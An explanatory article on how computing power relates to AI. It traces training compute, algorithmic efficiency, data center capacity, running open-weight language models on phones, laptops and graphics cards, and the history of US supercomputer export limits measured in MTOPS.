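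AlexNet's two graphics cards cost about $1,000. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That spending includes the cost of running models for customers.

### Algorithmic progress

Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed this in 2022 with Chinchilla, a model that had a quarter as many parameters as the earlier Gopher but was trained on more than four times as much text. Epoch AI puts the training computation for each at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, yet Chinchilla did better on almost every test because DeepMind had found a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of text.

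The most direct way to measure such progress is to choose a level of performance and record how much compute each new method needs to reach it. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for AlexNet's accuracy on photographs. By 2019 researchers could match that accuracy with one forty-fourth of the compute used in 2012, which means the amount needed had halved every 16 months. On a one-teraflop machine, training to that accuracy would take 5.4 days with the 2012 method and about three hours with the 2019 method.

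Developers rarely retrain an old language model to the same score, so researchers estimate statistically how fast the compute needed for a given score falls. Anson Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula relating prediction error to the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the year, and treated the effect of the year as algorithmic progress. By this measure, the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, though the data were consistent with anything from 5 to 14 months. In its analysis of the longest useful training run, Epoch AI assumes that the requirement falls threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold.

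DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, fits this rate. Training it took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth as much as GPT-4, and it scored higher than the original GPT-4 on common tests of knowledge and mathematics. The computing needed to match GPT-4 therefore fell by a factor of at least 2.8 per year. Part of the gain came from better training data, which this kind of measurement includes under algorithmic progress.

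Epoch AI's range of two- to sixfold a year leads to very different estimates within a few years. If the computing needed to match a given model has fallen threefold a year since March 2023, a developer could match the original GPT-4 in December 2026 with about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3 took. It would take 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the slowest rate in the range and 2.6 × 10^22 at the fastest. Even the lowest of these totals would take a one-teraflop machine more than 800 years.

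In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT asked whether algorithmic progress is independent of the amount of compute. Ho's work implied that methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years and found that the innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements described in the literature explained less than a further tenfold, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

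The group then compared two network designs at several scales. The LSTM reads a text one token at a time, while the transformer, which replaced it after 2017, can compare all the tokens directly. The transformer's advantage grew as the models got larger. Suppose, for example, that two designs are equally good at 10^16 FLOP, and the newer one's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. To match it, the older design would need twice as much compute at 10^17 FLOP and 128 times as much at 10^23 FLOP.

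After accounting for this effect, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a nearly 7,000-fold gain at the largest scales, most of it from the change to transformers. The result relies on extrapolation, since nobody has trained an LSTM with as much compute as GPT-4 used. But it suggests that someone with a few graphics cards has gained far less from new methods than the usual figures imply.

Forecasters sometimes multiply fivefold growth in compute by threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency to get a fifteenfold annual increase in "effective compute". But if some of the efficiency gains appear only at larger scales, the two rates aren't independent, and slower growth in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress.

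### Data centers in November 2026

The 96 largest known AI data centers had a combined capacity of 15.8 million H100-equivalents, according to November 2026 figures from Epoch AI reported by ITPro. The two largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, together had 2,120,369. An H100 peaks at just under 1,000 teraflops at 16-bit precision, so the 96 sites have a combined peak of roughly 15.6 billion teraflops.

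Estimates of the computing capacity of the largest AI sites change within weeks. An Epoch AI listing of 96 sites put Colossus 2 at the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s. A newer version covers 99 sites and puts it at 1.475 million, with Abilene unchanged at 1.02 million, so the two largest sites total about 2.5 million. Epoch AI bases its figures on satellite images, building permits and its knowledge of how such sites are built. The 99 sites can draw 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling, while New York City's demand peaks at 11 gigawatts.

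The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This is a better measure of the growth of AI hardware than the total in Epoch AI's database. When the database opened in late 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide, so much of the total's increase to 15.8 million comes from counting more sites.

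If Colossus 2 ran one training job at a third of its peak speed, it could repeat AlexNet's training in a thousandth of a second, GPT-3's in 11 minutes, GPT-4's in 12 hours and Grok 4's in 12 days. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta site, then the largest data center, could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month.

Enough chips exist for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, but companies are using many of them for other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. OpenAI needs that capacity to serve hundreds of millions of users and run experiments, as well as to train new models.

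### Has the need for compute outrun the hardware?

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used to train leading models grows 5-fold. If both rates continued, the largest training run's share of the world's AI computing power would double each year. Grok 4 used about 0.3 percent of the computing that the 96 sites could do in a year at a third of their peak speed. If that share doubled annually, it would reach 100 percent in about eight years.

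Other limits would apply sooner. A run of 10^28 FLOP would occupy all of Colossus 2 for nearly eight months, close to the longest run that Epoch AI considers worthwhile. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the world's chip supply because others still own much of that supply. As the two companies' share rises, their growth will depend more on total chip output. Companies already invest nearly $1 trillion a year in AI, and a large acceleration from that level would require drastic changes in the economy.

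The hardware an individual can buy fell behind the computing used to train leading AI models long ago. An RTX 5090, the graphics card that lowered the price of a 32-bit teraflop to $19, could sustain about 70 teraflops at 16 bits. At that rate, it would take under two hours to train AlexNet, 140 years to train GPT-3, and more than 220,000 years to train Grok 4.

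## Running a capable AI model on one personal computer

Many developers now release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so people can check whether a teraflop is enough to run advanced AI.

### A 30-billion-parameter model on one teraflop

A model with 30 billion parameters, a common size for home graphics cards, uses two operations per parameter, or 60 billion FLOP, to generate each token. A machine that sustained one teraflop could therefore generate about 16 tokens, or 12 words, per second, roughly three times as fast as most people read.

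Memory bandwidth is the harder requirement. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 15 gigabytes, so reading them all 16 times per second requires about 250 gigabytes per second. An ordinary desktop PC reads its main memory at less than 100 gigabytes per second, so it would write at most six or seven tokens per second, even with a faster processor.

For a single user, the number of tokens per second can't exceed the smaller of these two figures:

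- sustained FLOP/s ÷ (2 × parameters used per token);
- memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

On graphics cards the second figure is usually much smaller. The RTX 5090 reads 1.8 terabytes per second from its memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. This limits the card to 120 tokens per second with the example model. Running at that speed takes 7.2 teraflops, about 7 percent of the card's 32-bit peak.

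*Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting* (Bartlett, 2026) reports the speed of a 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020. The card wrote 44 tokens per second but read a prompt at 1,540 tokens per second, 35 times as fast, because it can apply each parameter it fetches from memory to hundreds of prompt tokens at once. At two operations per parameter per token, the card performed about 83 trillion operations per second while reading and 2.4 trillion while writing.

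Earlier teraflop devices had too little memory to run the example model. The $199 graphics card that reached a teraflop in 2008 had half a gigabyte, so holding the model would take 30 of them. The PlayStation 4 had eight gigabytes in total.

The conversation also takes up memory. The computer stores intermediate results for each earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them, and it reads them back as it generates text. Epoch AI assumes these results take about 7 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens in a typical model of this size. Reading them as well as the parameters would slow the 250-gigabyte-per-second machine from 16 tokens per second to 11.

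### Reading less for each token

Quantization, or storing each parameter in fewer bits, lets a computer generate text faster because it has less data to read. At 16 bits, the example model would take up 60 gigabytes and need a bandwidth of about one terabyte per second to generate text at the same speed. Some models use fewer than 4 bits per parameter. Bartlett tested one called Ternary Bonsai 2, in which every parameter is −1, 0 or +1. It generated 78 tokens per second, compared with 42 for a 4-bit model with the same number of parameters.

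Using fewer bits can reduce accuracy enough to matter in practice. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) describes using Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models in a small software business. The graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis still doesn't trust the models to work unsupervised. Their output sometimes repeats endlessly or contains made-up facts, most often when the models are quantized to fit a consumer card.

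Another way to reduce the work is to use a mixture-of-experts model, in which much of the network is divided into blocks called experts. A small part of the network selects a few of them for each token. If a 30-billion-parameter model uses only 3 billion parameters per token, it needs 6 billion FLOP and reads 1.5 gigabytes for each one. A machine with one teraflop and 250 gigabytes per second could run it at about 160 tokens per second. The machine would still have to store all 15 gigabytes, because the next token may need different experts. According to Epoch AI, such a model performs better than an ordinary one with 3 billion parameters but worse than one with 30 billion.

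A program called Strata keeps only the most frequently used experts on the graphics card and the full set in the PC's main memory. Hackaday's *AI On Your Gaming PC* (2026) reports that Strata can run a 125-billion-parameter Qwen model on an RTX 5070 card with 12 gigabytes of memory, in a PC with at least 32 gigabytes of main memory. Strata's developer says it generates 50 to 90 tokens per second.

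Software can also get more than one token from each reading of the parameters. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. This saves time because the card can do more arithmetic than generating one token at a time requires. On Bartlett's card, it raised the speed of one 27-billion-parameter model from 38 to over 60 tokens per second without changing the model's answers.

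### The same model on ASCI White

ASCI White, the fastest computer of 2001, sustained 7.2 teraflops on Linpack. At 60 billion FLOP per token, that is enough for 120 tokens per second, the same as the limit that memory bandwidth sets for an RTX 5090. The 30-billion-parameter model would also have fit in ASCI White's six terabytes of memory, since it takes up 240 gigabytes even at 64 bits per parameter.

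This calculation overestimates ASCI White's speed because it ignores attention and assumes that the machine could run a language model as efficiently as Linpack. ASCI White had 512 separate nodes with 16 processors each, according to TOP500. To write one token, the nodes would have to divide the work of each layer and combine their results before starting the next. A model of this size has about 60 layers and needs about two exchanges between nodes per layer. At 120 tokens per second, that leaves about 70 microseconds for each exchange and the arithmetic before it, which is probably too little for a network of that time. But even at 5 percent of that speed, ASCI White would have written six tokens per second, about as fast as people read.

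ASCI White could not have trained the model. Training on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion, or 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At 7.2 teraflops, that would take about 12,000 years, again assuming Linpack efficiency and no breakdowns. The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B could do the training in about five days at 40 percent utilization.

The training text would have taken up roughly 60 of ASCI White's 160 terabytes of disk space, and the finished 4-bit model would have fitted on four DVDs. The hardware to run such a model therefore existed in 2001, at the time of the teraflop forecasts, but nobody had the computing power or the network design to create one, and nobody had collected that much text.

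### What phones, laptops and graphics cards run

Phones can run models with a few billion parameters. Google's *Gemma 4* gives measured speeds for Gemma 4 E2B, a 2.58-gigabyte file that is one of the company's smallest open-weight models. It generated 52 tokens per second on a Samsung S26 Ultra, 56 on an iPhone 17 Pro, and 8 on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer the size of a credit card.

E2B's published score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is 43 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 42 percent, according to Epoch AI. The similar scores don't mean the phone model is as good as GPT-4 in general. E2B can write out its reasoning before it answers, which GPT-4 was not trained to do, and it has less room for facts because it is much smaller.

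Larger models are practical on a laptop. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026) compares three sizes of Gemma 4 on a MacBook Pro with 36 gigabytes of memory. With written reasoning switched off, the largest, a mixture-of-experts model with 25 billion parameters, passed 84 of 87 checks on tasks such as writing short functions and extracting data from sentences. The smallest, E4B, passed 80. It did worse on tasks that the larger models did not attempt, including arithmetic and logic (7 of 12) and text search patterns (2 of 6).

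Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, released a stronger laptop model in November 2026. Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion parameters, takes up about 20 gigabytes and needs a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that it scored 48 percent on the programming test DeepSWE. In a demonstration, it wrote a working flight simulator in a few minutes on a MacBook Pro with no internet connection.

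The following table shows how much arithmetic such models do while generating text, calculated from their measured speeds and the number of parameters they use per token.

| Model | Device | Tokens per second | Arithmetic while writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | iPhone 17 Pro | 56 | About 0.2 teraflops |
| Gemma 4 E4B | MacBook Pro, M4 Max chip | 101 | 0.9 teraflops |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, mixture of experts | RTX 3090 | 156–184 | 0.9–1.1 teraflops |
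| Qwen3.5-27B | RTX 3090 | 44 | 2.4 teraflops |

A good personal computer in 2026 thus uses roughly a sustained teraflop to write an answer. The forecasters of 2001 would have been right about the speed if they had meant a model of this kind, but a chip with that speed and the memory of its day would have been useless for running one.

### How long home hardware takes to catch up

In 2025 Epoch AI measured how long it takes for models that run on a home graphics card to match the performance of the best AI models. It calculated the largest model that would fit in the memory of NVIDIA's best consumer card at 4 bits per parameter, leaving room for 8,000 tokens of text and some other software. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090.

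Epoch AI then identified the best open-weight models within those limits and fitted a line to their test scores over time. It fitted another line to the scores of the best models of any size, and took the average distance between the lines as the lag.

| Test | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions on many subjects | 7.3 months |
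| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, in which users vote on pairs of answers | 12.4 months |

The Korean model EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent.

The true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular tests. The lag was longest on LM Arena, which is harder to prepare for because users ask whatever they like. Room for 8,000 tokens is also too little for many current uses. Epoch AI says some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens on average, which would take up about 16 gigabytes of memory. By its formula, an RTX 5090 could then run a model with at most about 25 billion parameters, instead of 40 billion. On the other hand, the study left out models that keep some of their parameters in the PC's main memory, as Strata does.

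The study's data end in August 2025. More recent figures cover open-weight models of any size, most of which are too big for a home computer. The best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. In cybersecurity, the gap is six to seven months, according to its *Data Insights*.

Open-weight models fall further behind the leading model when hardware is limited. The nonprofit Mozilla compared models on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The chip was apparently made for data centers, since an example in the article needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory.

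By November, the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Inkling 2 Mini scored 20, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In August 2025, the best home model was only 16 points behind the best model overall, with 53 against 69. Artificial Analysis has changed its tests since then, so we can't tell how much of the wider gap comes from harder questions. But an estimated lag of 6 to 12 months now looks optimistic for demanding work.

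Many everyday requests are not demanding. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared models small enough for local use with a Qwen model of 235 billion parameters on questions from real conversations. The best local model's answers were at least as good 28 percent of the time in April 2024 and 78 percent of the time by August 2025.

### What the strongest systems use

The largest open-weight models suggest how large the leading systems are. Thinking Machines' Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. It therefore needs 82 billion FLOP per token, about a third more than the 30-billion-parameter example, but at 4 bits per parameter it takes up 488 gigabytes, more than 30 times as much. In this comparison, a home computer falls short mainly in memory.

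Kimi K3, a Chinese model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, so 49 RTX 5090 cards would be needed to hold it. ASCI White could have held it in 2001. Tom's Hardware reports that the developers of one widely used inference program recommend at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 data-center chips for Kimi K3, and that Mozilla lists a setup with 64 or more.

The strongest systems also generate much more text for each task. A model working as an agent reads files, runs programs, checks the results and tries again, often for hours, and several agents can split a job. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled roughly every month.

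Running AI agents depends so heavily on memory that Epoch AI has developed a new hardware measure for it, the Inference Performance Index. The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier text, and it accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. By this measure, a GB300 equals eight of NVIDIA's older H200 chips, a far bigger advantage than it has in peak speed, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), another iXBT article. In a test with Kimi K3, though, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted performance. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its peak 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

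### How more computation buys better answers

A trained model can give better answers if it does more computation for each one, most commonly by writing out its reasoning first. The network performs a fixed number of steps for each token, which may be too few for a difficult problem, but it can write down intermediate results and use them to produce later tokens. A thousand tokens of reasoning take a thousand times as much computation as one token.

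*Think Fast* (2026) found that when models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, the best could solve half of the problems that take people about three minutes. The length of problem they can solve at this rate has doubled roughly once a year, about half as fast as for models that can reason in writing. Mozilla estimates that leading models with written reasoning and tools complete half of the tasks that take experts 8 to 12 hours. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much the extra computation contributes.

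A model can also make several attempts at the same problem. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.7^8, or 94 percent. To benefit fully, the user needs a way to recognize the right answer, such as running a program to see if it works. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it every time.

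Repeated attempts suit home computers especially well. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model with eight attempts did at least as well as a 32-billion-parameter model with one, while using less memory, time and energy. If the attempts run side by side, the computer can read each parameter once and use it for all eight. At 4 bits per parameter, it reads 3.5 gigabytes to write one token of each attempt, while the larger model needs 16 gigabytes for a single token. The arithmetic increases from 64 to 112 billion FLOP, but a graphics card has ample spare computing capacity.

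Inkling 2 Mini does some of the extra computation inside the network, by passing each token through its middle layers three times instead of once. This takes no additional space for parameters. In an experimental version, going from one pass to three raised the length of problems the model could solve without written reasoning from those that take a person 16 seconds to those that take 37, according to *20 ГБ и ноутбук*.

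More computation doesn't always help. When *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* switched on written reasoning for the largest Gemma model, the number of correct functions fell from ten out of ten to five, and the time rose from 51 seconds to 14 minutes. With reasoning on, the smallest model improved from five correct database queries out of eight to all eight.

### Is there a minimum machine?

No single speed makes a computer fast enough to run a capable AI model. Forecasters who compared computers with the brain had looked for such a speed for a human-level mind. Today, the same computer can give a better answer if it is allowed more time, and on some tasks a small model with many attempts can replace a larger one. Better training methods also keep reducing the computing power needed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a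 year, partly because hardware gets cheaper. It also found that much of the progress in the best results came from models that cost more to run, so a computer that can match last year's best results may be far too small for this year's.

A home computer without enough memory to hold Inkling could still run it by keeping all 488 gigabytes on a solid-state drive and reading the parameters it needs for each token. A fast drive reads about 7 gigabytes per second, and each token would need about 20 gigabytes, so the computer would write about one token every three seconds. An answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 16 hours. That speed might be acceptable for a single hard question, but not for a conversation or for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

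Speed matters most for large workloads. If an agent needs a million tokens for a programming task, the RTX 3090 can generate them in a little over six hours at 44 tokens per second. A hundred such tasks, one after another, would take 26 days. The card could run several at once, but each agent needs memory for its own text, and the 27-billion-parameter model already fills 17 of the card's 24 gigabytes. A company with a data center could run all hundred at once and finish the same day.

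## US export limits on computers, 1993 to 2006

The US government also used computing speed to help decide which machines American companies could sell abroad. Officials feared that potential adversaries would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft, or to break codes, so exporters of such machines needed a license from the Commerce Department. The government wanted to avoid restricting ordinary sales, which became harder as ordinary computers got faster.

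In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers, described in GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), and set limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

| Tier | Countries | License needed in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | None |
| 2 | Countries in Latin America, Africa, Asia, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones |
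| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya and a few others | Almost all exports prohibited |

Officials assigned countries to tiers according to their weapons programs, their own export controls and their relations with the United States, among other criteria. Exporters had to determine whether a buyer in tier 3 was civilian or military, although sometimes only the US government had the information needed to do so. The number of licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. After the change, 17 American computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

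Congress tightened the rules in November 1997. Companies had to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and officials had ten days to object. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* calls this the first such reversal in recent history. The president also had to justify every further increase in the threshold to Congress, in a report covering the supply of such computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on US security.

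### How MTOPS worked

The Commerce Department began to use MTOPS in 1991. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the part of the department that administers export controls, gives the full formula, which has three steps:

1. For each computing element, usually an arithmetic unit, find how many million operations it can complete per second.
2. Multiply that rate by 1/3 + (bits per number)/96. The factor is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers. Keep the highest result.
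3. Add up the results for all elements. The fastest element counts in full, and the others count at 75 percent if they share a memory. If they have separate memories, the percentage falls in stages, to 30 percent or less for every element after the 256th.

Intel's 733-megahertz Pentium III, a 1999 PC processor, is an example. It could complete two additions and two multiplications of 32-bit numbers in each clock cycle. The formula treats the circuits for addition and multiplication as separate elements. Each performs 1,466 million operations per second, which the second step reduces to 977. The total is 977 + 0.75 × 977, or 1,710 MTOPS, the figure GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists for this chip.

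The highest limit in MTOPS, set in January 2002, was 190,000. That would equal 0.19 teraflops if all the operations were at 64 bits and every processor counted in full. The formula also counted operations on shorter numbers, which, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, overstated the scientific computing power of machines with ordinary processors by up to a factor of two. For such a machine, the limit was therefore somewhere between 0.1 and 0.19 teraflops of peak speed, close to the sustained speed needed to enter the TOP500 in June 2002. The conversion is less reliable for machines with hundreds of processors, because the formula heavily discounted most of them.

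By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was outdated, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). The measure did not account for how fast a processor could fetch data from memory, an omission Rogers also criticized in comparisons of clock speed. At a meeting in December 1997, experts had found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

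### From one PC to dozens

At the beginning of 1993, exporters needed a license for any computer above 12.5 MTOPS, the level of a commonly available machine with an Intel 486 chip, according to the Washington Monthly. That September the Clinton administration raised the limit to 194 MTOPS, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). By October 1995 the limit was 1,500 MTOPS, and officials said that former supercomputer technology was now available in laptops (Los Angeles Times' *Clinton to Ease Export Rules on Computers*). From 1996 on, the limits in this table are for tier 3.

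| Announced | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| September 1993 | 194 MTOPS | 194 MTOPS |
| By October 1995 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports seven revisions of the limit and a nearly thousandfold increase in eight years, which matches the rise from 194 to 190,000 MTOPS. From the old limit of 12.5 MTOPS, the increase is more than 15,000-fold.

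Home computers improved much more slowly than the export limit rose. The Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations* cites Intel's ratings of about 930 to 2,630 MTOPS for the Pentium III. The highest of these is about 210 times the limit of early 1993. A single PC could reach the limit in early 1993, but by January 2001 the limit was 85,000 MTOPS, equal to about 32 of the fastest Pentium IIIs.

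The limit rose faster than PC performance because officials based it on servers with more and more processors. The limits announced in July 1999 roughly matched computers with four and eight of the Pentium processors that Intel expected to sell a year later. In August 2000 officials chose 28,000 MTOPS because they expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year. The limit of 190,000 MTOPS corresponded to a server with 32 processors, each almost twice as fast as those in the eight-processor machine.

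### The Power Mac G4

In August 1999 a home computer, Apple's new Power Mac G4, exceeded the limit for military buyers in tier 3, which was still 2,000 MTOPS. According to GAO, the 400-megahertz version of its Motorola processor rated 2,469 MTOPS. 2,000 MTOPS was also the level at which exporters had to notify the government of sales to other tier 3 buyers.

Apple advertised the machine as a supercomputer. A television commercial showed tanks surrounding it while a narrator said the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon. That was an exaggeration, since anyone in Western Europe or Japan could buy one without a license. A civilian in China could also buy one if no US agency objected within ten days.

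The government had announced higher limits a month before Apple introduced the computer, but the increase to 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers did not take effect until early 2000. Meanwhile, the 2,000-MTOPS rule covered a lot of ordinary trade. From November 1997 to August 1999, officials cleared 4,092 computers above that level for export to tier 3 countries, nearly half of them to China, and only 141 of the 4,092 needed a license.

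### The argument from wide availability

The government raised the limits mainly because nobody could control computers that were so widely sold. It relied heavily on a 1995 study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Seymour Goodman and colleagues at Stanford University. The study judged how hard a computer was to control by its power, size, price and ease of upgrading, how many units companies sold, and whether they sold through dealers. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. Owners replaced such machines after about two years, and the manufacturer might then lose track of the old ones.

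GAO found no data or analysis behind these conclusions. The researchers had not calculated what it would cost to track the machines, and their estimates of how many units would make tracking difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS if anything below 4,000 was uncontrollable.

Foreign competition was weaker than the government argued. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the market abroad, and Japan, Germany and Britain had export controls of their own. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. The machines were widely available largely because American companies sold them, so each increase in the limit helped to justify the next by making them more available. The government had a better case where buyers could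 assemble computers themselves. The United States did not generally control exports of processors and other parts to civilian buyers, who could use them to build machines with four or eight processors.

Officials had also given up looking for a speed below which computers were harmless. The president's report of July 1999 stated that the military used computers of every speed, and that no limit could separate significant military uses from the rest. Officials instead tried to set each limit just above what risky buyers could get from non-American suppliers, according to *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report on export controls. In January 2001 the Clinton administration went further and concluded that there were no "meaningful or effective control measures" for computer hardware, according to IT World Canada's *U.S. government throws in towel on computer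 export limits*.

### The 2002 review

GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, closely examined the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. In August 2001, a coalition of computer companies asked for a higher limit. In December, the Bush administration told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies as the servers' makers.

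GAO contacted all ten and found that by May 2002 only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Some planned to start in 2003 or later, while others had no plans to make one because they saw too little software and too few customers for such a powerful machine. IT World Canada reported that even Hewlett-Packard, Itanium's biggest backer, had no server with more than 16 of the chips.

Defense officials told GAO that company representatives had expected 32-processor servers to sell in large numbers and had warned that foreign competitors would take the market if the export limit stayed the same. The Commerce Department could have checked this with a formal study of foreign supply, but senior officials said they lacked the resources. The sales at stake were small. In 2001 the department received 16 license applications for computers at or above the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them,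 including six for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such computers to China, Russia or India that year.

The administration's report contained little about military uses. The new limit of 190,000 MTOPS left uncontrolled the computers that met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. Defense officials said they had chosen the number based on the market and what they believed they could control.

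On national security, the administration argued that fast computers were of little value to countries without experience in using them. It did not discuss China and Russia, although earlier presidential reports had described both as having the necessary expertise. A 2001 Energy Department report had concluded that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese nuclear weapons designers. Once a computer was in China, American officials often could not find out how it was used. They had more than 700 inspections outstanding there, and the Chinese government decided when they could visit.

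The Commerce Department rejected the criticism and said it had reviewed the matter thoroughly. It argued that mass-produced Itanium chips and equipment for linking computers already made high performance widely available, even if the big servers were late. It also pointed out that most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, wanted to stop controlling computer exports altogether. The United States had raised its limit without the group's agreement, while the group's limit remained at 28,000 MTOPS.

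The State Department admitted gaps in the administration's report but defended its main conclusion, that governments could no longer control such computers effectively. The Defense Department did not respond to the findings and said only that it was already reviewing computer export controls. GAO called the decision "analytically weak" and premature. Its evidence on the 32-processor servers is convincing but doesn't settle whether buyers could get the same computing power in another way.

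### Could linked small computers match a large one?

A limit on single machines achieves little if a buyer can link uncontrolled computers into a cluster that does the same work. GAO had called the export controls ineffective for this reason in 2000, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS and clusters of ordinary parts had reached about 70,000. The Commerce Department quoted GAO's own conclusion in its reply two years later.

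Clusters also had drawbacks. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, estimated in 2000 that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel computers sold as complete systems. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, but without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The laboratory thought this would matter less in China and India, where skilled labor was cheap. Some experts also believed certain military software could not run well on a cluster, because it could not be split into parallel parts or had to produce answers very quickly in battle.

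A Defense Department study of October 2001 concluded that clusters could not match the overall performance of complete systems, and that their existence did not justify lifting controls on all fast computers. The State Department replied that clusters could do the same work in the vast majority of applications. It argued that weapons designers did not need immediate answers, so a less powerful machine would only make them wait slightly longer. It added that American weapons laboratories were themselves moving to clusters.

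The Defense Department was divided. Officials responsible for science and for technology security policy thought the controls were ineffective because other countries could build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought those countries still faced significant obstacles to building them.

The cost of PCs at the time supports the State Department's view. At the prices Eder calculated in March 2002, about 106 PCs, costing $75,000 in total, would have delivered 0.19 teraflops. Some programs would have run badly on them, but a country that mainly needed more raw arithmetic speed could have gotten around the limit cheaply.

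### Setting the limit by danger or by sales

Under the 1997 law, the president was to consider both danger and availability, which can lead to very different limits. A limit based on danger would have had to be low enough to cover practically every computer, because the Energy Department found in 1998 that personal computers were adequate for the simple nuclear weapons a new nuclear state was likely to build.

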